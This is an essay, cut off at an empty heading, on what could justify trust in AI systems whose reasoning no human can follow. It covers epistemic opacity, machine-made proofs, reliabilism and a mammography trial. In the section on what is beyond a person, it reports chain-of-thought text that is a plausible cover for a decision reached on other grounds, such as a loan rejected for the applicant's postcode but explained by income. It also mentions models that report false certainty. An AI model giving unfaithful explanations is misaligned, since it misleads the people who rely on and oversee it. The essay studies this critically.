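# Grounds for trusting AI systems whose reasoning no human can follow

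## What it means for an AI system to exceed human comprehension

People now use results from artificial intelligence (AI) systems without being able to follow how the systems reached them. The best known are large language models, programs that generate text, computer code and mathematics by passing numbers through billions of parameters. These parameters are set by a training process rather than by programmers, and in general nobody can tell from them why a model gave a particular answer. Sometimes the written support for an answer is also too long to read, as with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which appeared in November 2026 and runs to 17 million lines.

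The question of what could justify trust in such results belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and its justification. Laboratories, regulators and users also face it in practice when they decide what to rely on. Philosophers of science encountered it before language models existed, in computer simulations of systems such as the climate, and most of the vocabulary comes from their debate.

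### Epistemic opacity

The central term, epistemic opacity, comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) quotes a 2004 passage in which Humphreys called simulations epistemically opaque because most of their steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification". *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines the term for processes of any kind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is essentially epistemically opaque if no being of that person's kind could know them all. Study may remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity. Humphreys held that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because no person or group could in practice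 reproduce so many computations.

An AI system whose reasoning no human can follow contrasts with a mathematical proof that a reader can go through line by line. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. Euclid's half-page proof that there are infinitely many primes is an example. Tymoczko argued that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof that four colours suffice for any flat map was not surveyable, because a computer had to check more than 1,000 configurations. Humphreys pointed out that one mathematician may need a proof to spell out a step that another finds too trivial to mention, so what counts as a relevant element depends partly on the reader.

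Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, include surveyability in the definition of opacity. In their version, a process is opaque to someone who lacks access to all the steps of the justification and cannot survey them. Someone can have access to every step without being able to survey them all. For example, a log file may record every operation a computer performed but be far too long for anyone to check.

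Beisbart thinks that Humphreys's phrase "epistemically relevant elements" leads to a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the solution of the equations for one moment of simulated time, they are relevant, but few enough for a scientist to know. If they are small, such as single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits language models fairly well. Someone with unlimited patience could verify every multiplication behind a model's advice to prefer one drug to another and learn that the hardware multiplies correctly, but still not know why the model gave that advice.

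### Degrees and sources of opacity

San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that Humphreys's definitions allow opacity to come in degrees, even though they read like a yes-or-no test. The same process can become less opaque to one person over time, it can be more opaque to one person than to another, and two processes can differ in how opaque they are to the same person. Opacity varied between people even before electronic computers. During the French Revolution, teams of human calculators compiled mathematical tables in decimal units. Each calculator needed to understand only her own step, while a master mathematician could in principle survey the whole, as *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* recounts. San Pedro adds that essential opacity cannot fall below a minimum set by the nature of the agent.

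His worked example is a pendulum. If θ is the angle of swing, L the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity, the motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

Standard methods of solution fail on this equation, so a computer has to work through it numerically, in more steps than anyone would check. For small swings, however, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation with the solution

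θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

where θ₀ is the starting angle. A student with some calculus can derive this and check every line. Expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one, though at a price, since the formula holds only for small swings and the original question was about swings of any size. San Pedro also considers the objection that the opacity has merely moved into the expert's knowledge of when the shortcut is safe, and he does not fully dispose of it.

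Julian Newman regards opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering, because programmers who build in well-separated modules can find and correct errors without tracing every path through the program. Durán and Formanek, who discuss his view, reply that good engineering also creates opacity, since it deliberately hides low-level detail from people working at a higher level. Newman's remedy would help even less with a trained neural network, because no engineer laid out its internal structure in modules.

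Both sides of that exchange attribute the problem to what people do or fail to do. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, in simulations and in machine learning, does not arise from the agent's limits and would not be reduced by improving the agent. A calculation by Symons and Horner (2016), in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, may illustrate what he means. A program of 1,000 lines with one yes-or-no branch every ten lines has 100 branches, and so up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, paths. At one test per second, testing them all would take about 10¹³ times the lifetime of the universe, which Symons and Horner put at 10¹⁷ seconds. Even if a machine ran each test in the time a signal takes to cross one metre at the speed of light, the job would take some 10,000 lifetimes of the universe.

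A defender of Humphreys could answer that finite speed is also a limit of the agent. That is fair, but every possible agent shares this limit, so replacing the human reader with a faster or cleverer one would not remove it. The calculation rules out exhaustive testing as a way of earning trust in software, but it does not show that such trust is hopeless.

### Four things that may be beyond a person

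"Nobody understands this system" can mean at least four things. It may refer to the system's internal computation, the reasoning it writes out, its answer, or the effects of acting on that answer. A person can fail to understand any one of these and still understand the others.

The internal computation of a language model is opaque to nearly everyone. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, notes that neither users nor engineers can follow in real time the steps that lead to an output. The output itself may still be clear. A model asked for the prime factors of 8,051 may return 83 and 97 by a route that nobody can trace, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers on paper.

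A model's written reasoning is separate from the computation that produced it. Many models generate intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this text was a plausible-sounding explanation for an output already determined on other grounds. For example, a model might reject a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but write three clear sentences about the applicant's income. A reader could follow those sentences easily and still not know how the model made the decision. A faithful explanation would describe how the system actually reached its answer, whether or not it sounded convincing. Citations alone do not give users "epistemic access", which *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses to mean the practical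 ability to inspect and contest the basis of an output.

A person can understand how a computer produces an answer and still be unable to understand the answer. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that uses known physics to follow every molecule in a glass of water. The output would be a huge amount of computer tape, and a person reading it would have no idea where to look for the turbulence or the temperature.

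Effects are harder to determine, because they depend on what other people do. Suppose that a benefits office adopts a one-page rule drafted by a model. Every clerk can understand the rule without knowing how claimants, landlords and neighbouring offices will adapt to it over five years. Schliesser expects organisations to redesign whole procedures around language models, removing steps that people could previously survey, and he worries that the causes of failures will be hard to find. Air crash investigators can use flight recorders and wreckage to reconstruct the cause. When a language model is involved in a disaster, investigators may establish that its output contributed but still be unsure which instructions or internal states produced that output.

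### What exactly is being trusted

Trust involves risk, so a person who has nothing to lose from a wrong answer does not need to trust the system that gave it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi et al. (2020) add that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep to some "contract", a stated or implied account of what it should do. Saying "I trust this model" is therefore incomplete without saying what one trusts it to do.

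Trust in a system can therefore differ from trust in a single result. Jacovi and Miller describe a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. In an extreme version of their example, the model is right on every case of one recognisable type and wrong on every case of another. A user who knows this pattern can rely on the model completely for the first type. For Jacovi and Miller, trust that a model is correct means that the user can tell its good cases from its bad ones, which average accuracy does not show. Conversely, a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 gives users excellent reason to accept its next answer but does not help them find the one that is wrong. Users do not need to trust the source of a result such as 83 × 97 = 8,051, because they can check the multiplication themselves.

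Competence also differs from honesty. *O'Neill 1*, a case study from the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, sets out the philosopher Onora O'Neill's advice that people who want to place trust well should get some sense of others' competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters". Marchal and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI systems. Competence is the ability to get things right. They treat a machine's honesty as a pattern of behaviour, which need not involve intentions and includes avoiding false statements and disclosing the limits of what the system can reliably answer. A weak forecasting model that attaches low confidence to its guesses is honest without being very competent. A strong one that reports certainty because its training rewarded confident reports is competent but not honest, and its user will find this fault harder to notice.

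The distinction matters more as systems improve. When people know the right answers, they can score a system against them. Once a system surpasses human knowledge in a field, Marchal and colleagues write, evaluators will have to judge its process instead, using criteria such as whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and internally consistent. But they also warn that written reasoning can be plausible without reporting how the system reached its answer. They propose requiring faithful reasoning from future systems, and acknowledge that current techniques fall short of it.

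### Warranted trust and its possible grounds

Trust is warranted when it is based on good reasons to think that the system or the result deserves it. Trust based only on fluent prose or a professional-looking interface is not warranted, even if the answer turns out to be right. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes the condition as causal, meaning that the system's trustworthiness must bring about the trust. A patient who believes an excellent diagnostic program because it has a soothing voice does not meet this condition, and is only lucky that the program deserves trust.

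A ground is the kind of reason on which warranted trust rests. For an AI system the candidates are:

- understanding, where a person follows the steps and sees that they support the result;
- a track record, which is one of several kinds of evidence for reliability under computational reliabilism, the view that a process justifies belief if it yields true results often enough;
- a check of the answer by a person who could not have produced it;
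- help from other AI systems that enables a person to judge better, for example by arguing against the answer;
- a chain of AI systems that check one another, with people checking only some of the links.

When an AI system's reasoning exceeds human comprehension, people cannot rely on another person's understanding of it, as they can when they trust a human expert. People's minds are often opaque to one another, as *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) observes, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that trust in a method may be established without knowing how it works. Most patients could not follow their surgeon's reasoning, but their trust draws on the understanding of other surgeons, who can say whether her past successes resemble the present case or whether an examination tested the right skills.

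When a system is essentially opaque, there is no specialist whose understanding we can fall back on. Durán and Formanek state the sceptical worry that if justification requires surveying the process, and no human can survey it, then nobody is justified in believing the result. They respond by looking for support outside the process. The remaining grounds all offer such support, but each raises a question that an expert's understanding would otherwise have settled. With a track record, someone must decide which entries were really successes and whether they bear on a new and harder problem. With a check, someone must know that it tests the property that matters, and with an AI assistant, that the errors it points out are real.

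## The view that trust requires human understanding

This view holds that no other ground for trust fully replaces human understanding, so a result that nobody understands never warrants as much trust as one that somebody understands can.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes illustrates the view's appeal. A student who follows the proof can see that the argument works for this theorem, which a system's record of past successes could not show her. She also knows which steps depend on which assumptions, so she can tell whether the argument still holds if someone alters the question slightly. She can show her classmates the proof, so they don't have to take her word for any of this.

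### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

In 1979 Tymoczko considered Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought that because nobody could survey the computer's work, belief in the theorem had to rest partly on something outside mathematics. Duede and Davey (2025), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, identify that something as the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims. People support this premise by testing programs, much as they would test a thermometer. On Tymoczko's account, mathematicians know the four-colour theorem empirically, through a kind of experiment, whereas they know Euclid's theorem a priori, by reasoning alone.

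The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote Tymoczko's conclusion that accepting the four-color theorem meant "changing the sense of the underlying concept of 'proof'". He agreed that mathematicians knew the theorem was true, roughly as physicists know the mass of the electron. But he thought they had lost the special kind of justification that mathematics had always offered, and that their knowledge now carried "the uncertainty of our instruments".

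### Koskinen on results that nobody can vouch for

Tymoczko wrote about one theorem. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, makes an argument about science in general, where researchers get most of what they use from other people. She follows the philosopher Annette Baier in separating trust from reliance, because a person we trust can betray us, while a thing we rely on can only disappoint us. When we cross a bridge, we rely on the bridge and trust its engineers. Koskinen's argument has five premises.

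1. Scientists have to depend on work that they lack the time or expertise to check.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only if it runs through people who can answer for their work, under the control of institutions such as peer review.
3. Instruments fit into this arrangement because somebody understands how each one works and can answer for it.
4. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, not even its developers, so nobody can answer for it in that way.
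5. The system cannot answer for itself, because it is not an agent capable of taking responsibility.

On this view, scientists who base results on an AI system whose reasoning no human can follow depend on it blindly, and no person can vouch for the system's part in those results.

Scientists can test the system, as Durán and Formanek recommend. Koskinen agrees that this describes current practice well, but she points out that testing does not supply an accountable person who understands the process. She gives the example of a small, garish patch that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When someone placed a printed copy in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene as a toaster. A scientist will probably notice if a system labels a seagull as a toaster, but may well miss an equally serious mistake that looks more plausible.

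Another reply is that human minds are opaque too, and that scientists rely on their own memories without knowing how memory works. Koskinen answers that science does not accept a person's mental processes as a justification. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but she then has to support it with evidence that others can examine. When an opaque system produces a claim, there may be no such independent support.

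That answer also limits Koskinen's argument, as she acknowledges. If an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and people then establish it by other means, the system's opacity does no harm. A machine-written proof that anyone can run through a checking program also seems harmless, since the check does not depend on how the model found the proof. Her worry is most serious when the output is itself the evidence, as when a classifier sorts ten million galaxy images that nobody will look at again.

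Even then, answering for an instrument probably does not require fully understanding it. A hospital pharmacist can answer for a drug on the basis of well-run trials without knowing how it works in the body. Koskinen would probably reply that instruments embody value judgements, such as how many healthy patients a cancer classifier may alarm in order to miss fewer tumours, and that somebody has to take responsibility for them. Developers can choose and publish the classifier's threshold without understanding the network. But a trained system may also make trade-offs that nobody chose, and there is no one to ask about those. Koskinen concludes only that philosophers have no satisfactory account of AI-based science, not that its results lack warrant.

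### De Toffoli and Duede on reasons that do not rest on testimony

In mathematics nobody should have to vouch for anything, because readers can check a proof themselves. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue from this feature of proofs:

1. Mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives reasons for believing a theorem that do not rest on testimony. In principle, anyone can go back over it alone.
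2. A proof can do this only if people can grasp it and share it with one another.
3. People cannot grasp or share the AI-generated proofs.

People who hold this view conclude that AI proofs no human can follow are not proofs in the sense that matters, even if their conclusions are true. The leading example they give is the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two expert organisations confirmed it a day after its release (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), but it came without a paper explaining the argument.

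In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes the same situation from his own experience. He believes claims that people have verified in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He contrasts it with an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. A reader who tries to refute the claim by picturing a line that crosses the circle three times will fail, and the failed attempt convinces her. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who regards deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean can take the sceptic's place, but then the mathematician learns only whether the proof passed.

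Although the ideal is for mathematicians to check proofs for themselves, De Toffoli and Duede concede that in practice they trust one another for tools from outside their own specialities. Fukui (2026) gives an extreme case in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read the whole. Most mathematicians who use the classification are relying on testimony. De Toffoli and Duede could still reply that each part of that proof had an author who understood it, so a doubter could find someone to question, whereas parts of a machine-made proof may never have had such an author.

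### DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis on the social process

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read its proof, criticise it, break it down, generalise it and absorb it into other work. The two computer scientists first made this argument in 1979, in a paper with Alan Perlis that opposed attempts to prove by formal logic that programs work. The social process needs human attention, which is limited, and proofs that people can read. An unreadable machine-made proof cannot go through it, so DeMillo and Lipton conclude that such a proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

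In 2026, DeMillo and Lipton criticized OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI noted that Lean had verified 162 of them. DeMillo and Lipton replied that "correctness is not comprehension", and that the release would force mathematicians to spend their limited time sifting through text that a company had produced at almost no cost.

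Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, offers some support for the social premise. A common explanation of mathematicians' confidence is that someone could in principle expand an ordinary proof into a formal one. Pelc argues that formal derivations would be so long that this possibility cannot add to confidence "in the present state of knowledge". That state has changed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, more than 13 million lines long, in eleven days. When a formal proof exists, a computer can check it, so people don't have to rely on the mere possibility of one.

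The social process has also been less reliable than DeMillo and Lipton imply. Fukui recounts that the celebrated mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky discovered, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. The error had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, were reportedly "99% certain" of the proof but unable to check all the computations. Hales then led a project to formalise the whole proof, and a proof assistant had checked it in full by 2014.

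Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist with no mathematical post, also describes a failed proof of his own. He had submitted a sixty-page paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square, a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum, can consist of nine different square numbers. Without looking for an error, the reviewer judged from the history of such attempts that the paper very probably contained one, and advised Fukui to formalise the argument in Lean. To do so, he had to state separately a claim that the last step relied on, and he then saw that the paper had never proved it. Fukui thinks DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about what the social process would be applied to. People now apply it to the formal statement before anyone finds a proof, and to the work of explaining the theorem afterwards.

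In mathematics, the strongest part of the understanding view concerns the formal statement. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides. Euler's contemporaries accepted a proof of it, but the sum is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. The problem was the meaning of "polyhedron", and mathematicians argued for another hundred years before they had a definition that excluded such cases.

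*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why a program cannot take over this work. Suppose someone wants a computer to check whether a formal statement S faithfully expresses an informal question Q. A computer can compare only formal objects, so somebody must first write Q formally, as S′. But S′ may not match Q, and checking that would take yet another formal version. The sequence stops only when a person judges, without mechanical help, that some formal statement means what they had in mind. Somebody therefore has to understand *what* a machine has proved. This is a far weaker requirement than understanding the proof, since a one-line statement may have a proof of several million lines.

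### Burge's reply

In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's claim that a computer proof yields only empirical knowledge. His reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of warrant, justification and entitlement. According to a review of his *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person has a justification for a belief when she can cite good reasons for it, but may have an entitlement to it without being able to cite any. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* adds that she need not even be able to recognise that she has the entitlement. Entitlement helps explain how young children can know things about the world.

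Duede and Davey explain how Burge extends this argument to computers. In the middle of a long proof, a mathematician recalls that she proved a lemma yesterday, and carries on. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, without first testing her memory or inferring the lemma from the fact that she remembers it. Burge concludes that she is entitled to trust her memory unless she has reason to doubt it, and that her knowledge remains a priori.

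He argues that Appel and Haken's computer played the same role as her memory. It went through 1,834 cases by the method they would have used by hand, only faster and without tiring, and at any moment they could in principle have said which case it had reached and what it was doing there. They inferred the theorem from the reasoning the machine carried out for them, and they tested the program only to make sure it would carry out that reasoning. On this view, the argument for the theorem does not rely on Tymoczko's premise about the reliability of computers.

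A language model is not a device of that kind, because nobody can say what method it is following. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that learns from examples to tell which maps need only four colours. It makes no mistakes on a test set, and then passes all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases. They think this would give strong inductive evidence for the theorem, but no a priori knowledge. If a model instead writes out a proof in formal steps, a separate and fully transparent program can check them, and its users can say what it is doing at any point, such as testing whether a standard rule permits inference 15,435. Duede and Davey argue that people who understand how the checker works can then know the theorem a priori, even if no human could read the proof or follow how the model found it.

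Eamon Duede is an author of both this argument and the article with De Toffoli on the Riemann proof. The two positions are consistent only if one can refuse to call something a proof without denying that it gives people knowledge.

Burge's comparison with memory is weak because the mathematician who remembers proving a lemma once understood it, whereas nobody has ever understood the lemmas in a machine-made proof. A defender can reply that the entitlement concerns only the validity of the steps, and that the checker tests each step as a person would. I think this reply works for trusting that the theorem is true, but it leaves out what else the mathematician gained from her lemma, such as a sense of where it might be useful. An entitlement also lapses when there is reason for doubt, so evidence of faults in the checking software would count against it.

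### Warrant and insight

The geometer William Thurston thought that the quarrel over the four-colour theorem came from a continuing desire to understand the proof, in addition to knowing that the theorem is true, and had little to do with doubt (quoted in Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*). He compared this to the experience of people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want the list.

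Weatherall and Wolfson also discuss Rav's 1999 thought experiment about an oracle that everyone knows to be right about every mathematical proposition. Rav believed that such an oracle would ruin mathematics, because mathematicians invent their concepts and methods while searching for proofs. But anyone who consulted it would have warrant for believing its answers. Any objection to AI proofs that would apply equally to the oracle must therefore be about insight rather than warrant.

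DeMillo and Lipton raise an objection of this sort. They suppose that the statement is perfect, the software flawless and the proof free of errors, and then ask what use the proof is. Knowing that a machine has solved a problem, they write, gives people no more insight than knowing that a supercomputer can calculate π to the trillionth digit. This objection grants that the result is true, and at the end of the paper they count Lean verifications among the "grounds for rational inference". Their argument about the social process instead concerns whether people are justified in believing a result, since nobody would need to filter an infallible oracle's answers for mistakes. Formal checking has weakened that argument more than any other part of their case.

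Koskinen's argument also concerns warrant, since the absence of an accountable expert would matter much less if everyone already knew that the classifier never made mistakes. De Toffoli and Duede are harder to classify. Testimony can supply warrant, and most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem reasonably do so on the word of others. An unreadable proof deprives mathematicians of insight and of a special kind of warrant, the kind Tymoczko found lacking, but they may still have good reason to believe the theorem. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark about the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", which assumes that the theorem is true.

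Insight still matters a great deal. Weatherall and Wolfson hold that producing correct proofs does not in itself contribute to mathematics, although they state that justification is not their main concern. They also allow that a theorem with an indigestible proof may be worth knowing because it helps to prove others. Fukui says mathematicians owe an "understanding debt" on the Riemann proof. They can establish that the theorem is true without that understanding, but nobody can apply the method to another problem until somebody understands why it works.

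A formal proof can provide warrant without insight because it can be checked without anyone understanding it. Most of what people ask of AI systems cannot be checked this way. If a model recommends a new bus network, the city council cannot run the plan through a proof assistant. Officials would normally look for mistakes by reading the reasons, and might notice that the plan assumes hospital staff travel only in the daytime. If they cannot follow the reasons, they lose both insight and their usual way of finding mistakes. They would then need some other ground for relying on the plan, such as evidence of how the model's earlier plans turned out.

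## The view that a record of reliable results is enough

Some philosophers think that evidence of how a system's earlier results turned out can be reason enough to trust its new ones.

### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of this view is computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which says that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations, holding that a person's belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation.

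A process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. The next cup is more likely to be good if the last good cup came from a reliable machine than if it was a lucky cup from a bad one. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Likewise, a person can have a justified belief without access to the steps inside the process that produced it, because the condition for justification doesn't mention those steps.

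Goldman's theory does not require the person to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive for science, because it cannot explain why scientists bother to test their programs. They therefore add a requirement. A scientist may believe a result without surveying the computation, but if she claims that the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons. These reasons come from four sources outside the computation:

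- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with the world. Researchers might compare a program's forecast of a disease with the records of earlier patients.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build different models of the same thing and see where they agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people, put its peak at nearly the same time, though they differed by 5–10% on how many people would fall ill.
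- **A history of successes and failures.** Programmers keep methods that have worked and learn from disasters such as Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists choose a simulation's assumptions and judge which results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

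A track record is therefore only part of the evidence. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and describes reliability as a propensity, meaning what an algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases. He groups the indicators of reliability into technical performance, use of accepted scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by a community.

His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. It suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Its search method had a good track record, and the links in its data between drugs, genes and diseases matched accepted biology. Other doctors then warned that baricitinib could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the debate clarified which patients the drug was suitable for.

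Durán does not think accuracy is enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán objects that criminality is a social and legal category, and that the network had no connection to any accepted theory of crime. He concludes that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because the network classified them as one.

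This example counts against the simplest version of the view, that a good score is enough. But it is also a problem for Durán, because he rejects the network based on what people already understand about crime. If an AI system produces a result far beyond current knowledge, people have less to compare it with.

### The regress argument against transparency

The main rival to computational reliabilism is transparency, which would justify an output by showing how the algorithm produced it. For an opaque system, this often requires additional software. Durán and Jongsma (2021) call this software an "interpretable predictor" in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. One example is LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. If a program diagnoses a patient with flu, LIME might show that sneezing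 and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

Reliabilists object that LIME's report is also the output of an algorithm, so the doctor needs a reason to think it describes the diagnostic program correctly. If only transparency can provide that reason, she needs another tool to explain LIME, then another to explain that tool, and so on without end. If she instead accepts LIME because it has done well in tests, she is judging it by its reliability, and she could have judged the diagnostic program the same way.

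This argument works against the claim that transparency is the only ground for trust, but explanations can still be useful. Suppose an image classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It may do well if the test photographs also show wolves in snow and huskies without it, but a well-tested explanation tool could reveal the mistake. The argument doesn't apply to a decision tree short enough to read, since nobody needs a second program to explain it.

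Reliabilism also faces a regress. Durán and Formanek note that a simulation of housing segregation is untrustworthy if the random-number generator that sets its starting positions is faulty. Trust in the simulation therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes, and they say they cannot answer where the chain ends. The same question arises when one AI system checks another and a third checks the second.

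### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening provides perhaps the best evidence for the reliabilist view. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the system marking suspicious areas. The system was Transpara, a neural network that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes.

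The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, those not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round. The table combines their results with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
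| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. It met this aim, since the rate with AI support was 0.88 times the control rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). But the interval includes 1, so the widely reported 12% fall could easily be due to chance. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

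It is less clear how much the women benefited from the extra detection. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared more than two years later, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel sees a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

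The trial justifies trust in a particular procedure, in which moderately to highly experienced radiologists used Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*) with one type of mammography machine. There is good reason to believe that this procedure finds more cancers at screening than double reading, with about as many false alarms and without a large increase in interval cancers. Nobody had to understand how the network recognises tumours to establish this. The trial does not justify letting the software read scans alone or trusting a different product.

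Even for this procedure, the record justifies only some of the conclusions people might draw from a result. Out of every 1,000 women screened with AI support, about 6 received a correct alarm and 15 a false one. A woman the clinic calls back therefore has only about a 30% chance of having cancer. Her doctor is justified in believing that she needs more tests, but not that she has cancer.

### The generality problem

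Any single use of a system belongs to many types of process. A Swedish clinic's reading of a woman's scan, for example, is an instance of machine-assisted image reading, of reading by Transpara 1.7.0 and an experienced radiologist, and of that combination reading dense breast tissue. Each type may have a different success rate, and it is unclear which type determines whether the doctor's belief is justified.

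Epistemologists call this the generality problem. If the type is too broad, it mixes good systems with bad ones. If it includes only this scan, it is 100% reliable when the answer is right and 0% reliable when the answer is wrong, so calling it reliable only means that the answer is right. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that assessing reliability requires "a method of determining the range of evaluation".

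This problem arose in tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service, described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When researchers ran it at 12 working sites, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold needed resetting. The good results came from a particular threshold and set of scans, so hospitals could not assume they would hold wherever the software was installed.

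Durán replies by making claims of reliability conditional on context. If a face-recognition method works well on uncovered faces, users can rely on it for those faces. When many people start wearing masks, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or developers extend the method. Clinical trials make similar limits explicit through a protocol in which researchers specify the system, the patients and the main outcome. This makes it harder to pick, after seeing the results, a type of process that makes the system look reliable.

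This reply is workable for a system with one well-defined job. It is less helpful for a chatbot that answers a question about tenancy law and then one about drug doses, since no protocol defines which questions belong together. Under Durán's condition, an indicator of reliability can also carry over to a new context only if the methods behind it are reliable there, which is often what the user needs to find out.

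### Reasons that users can access

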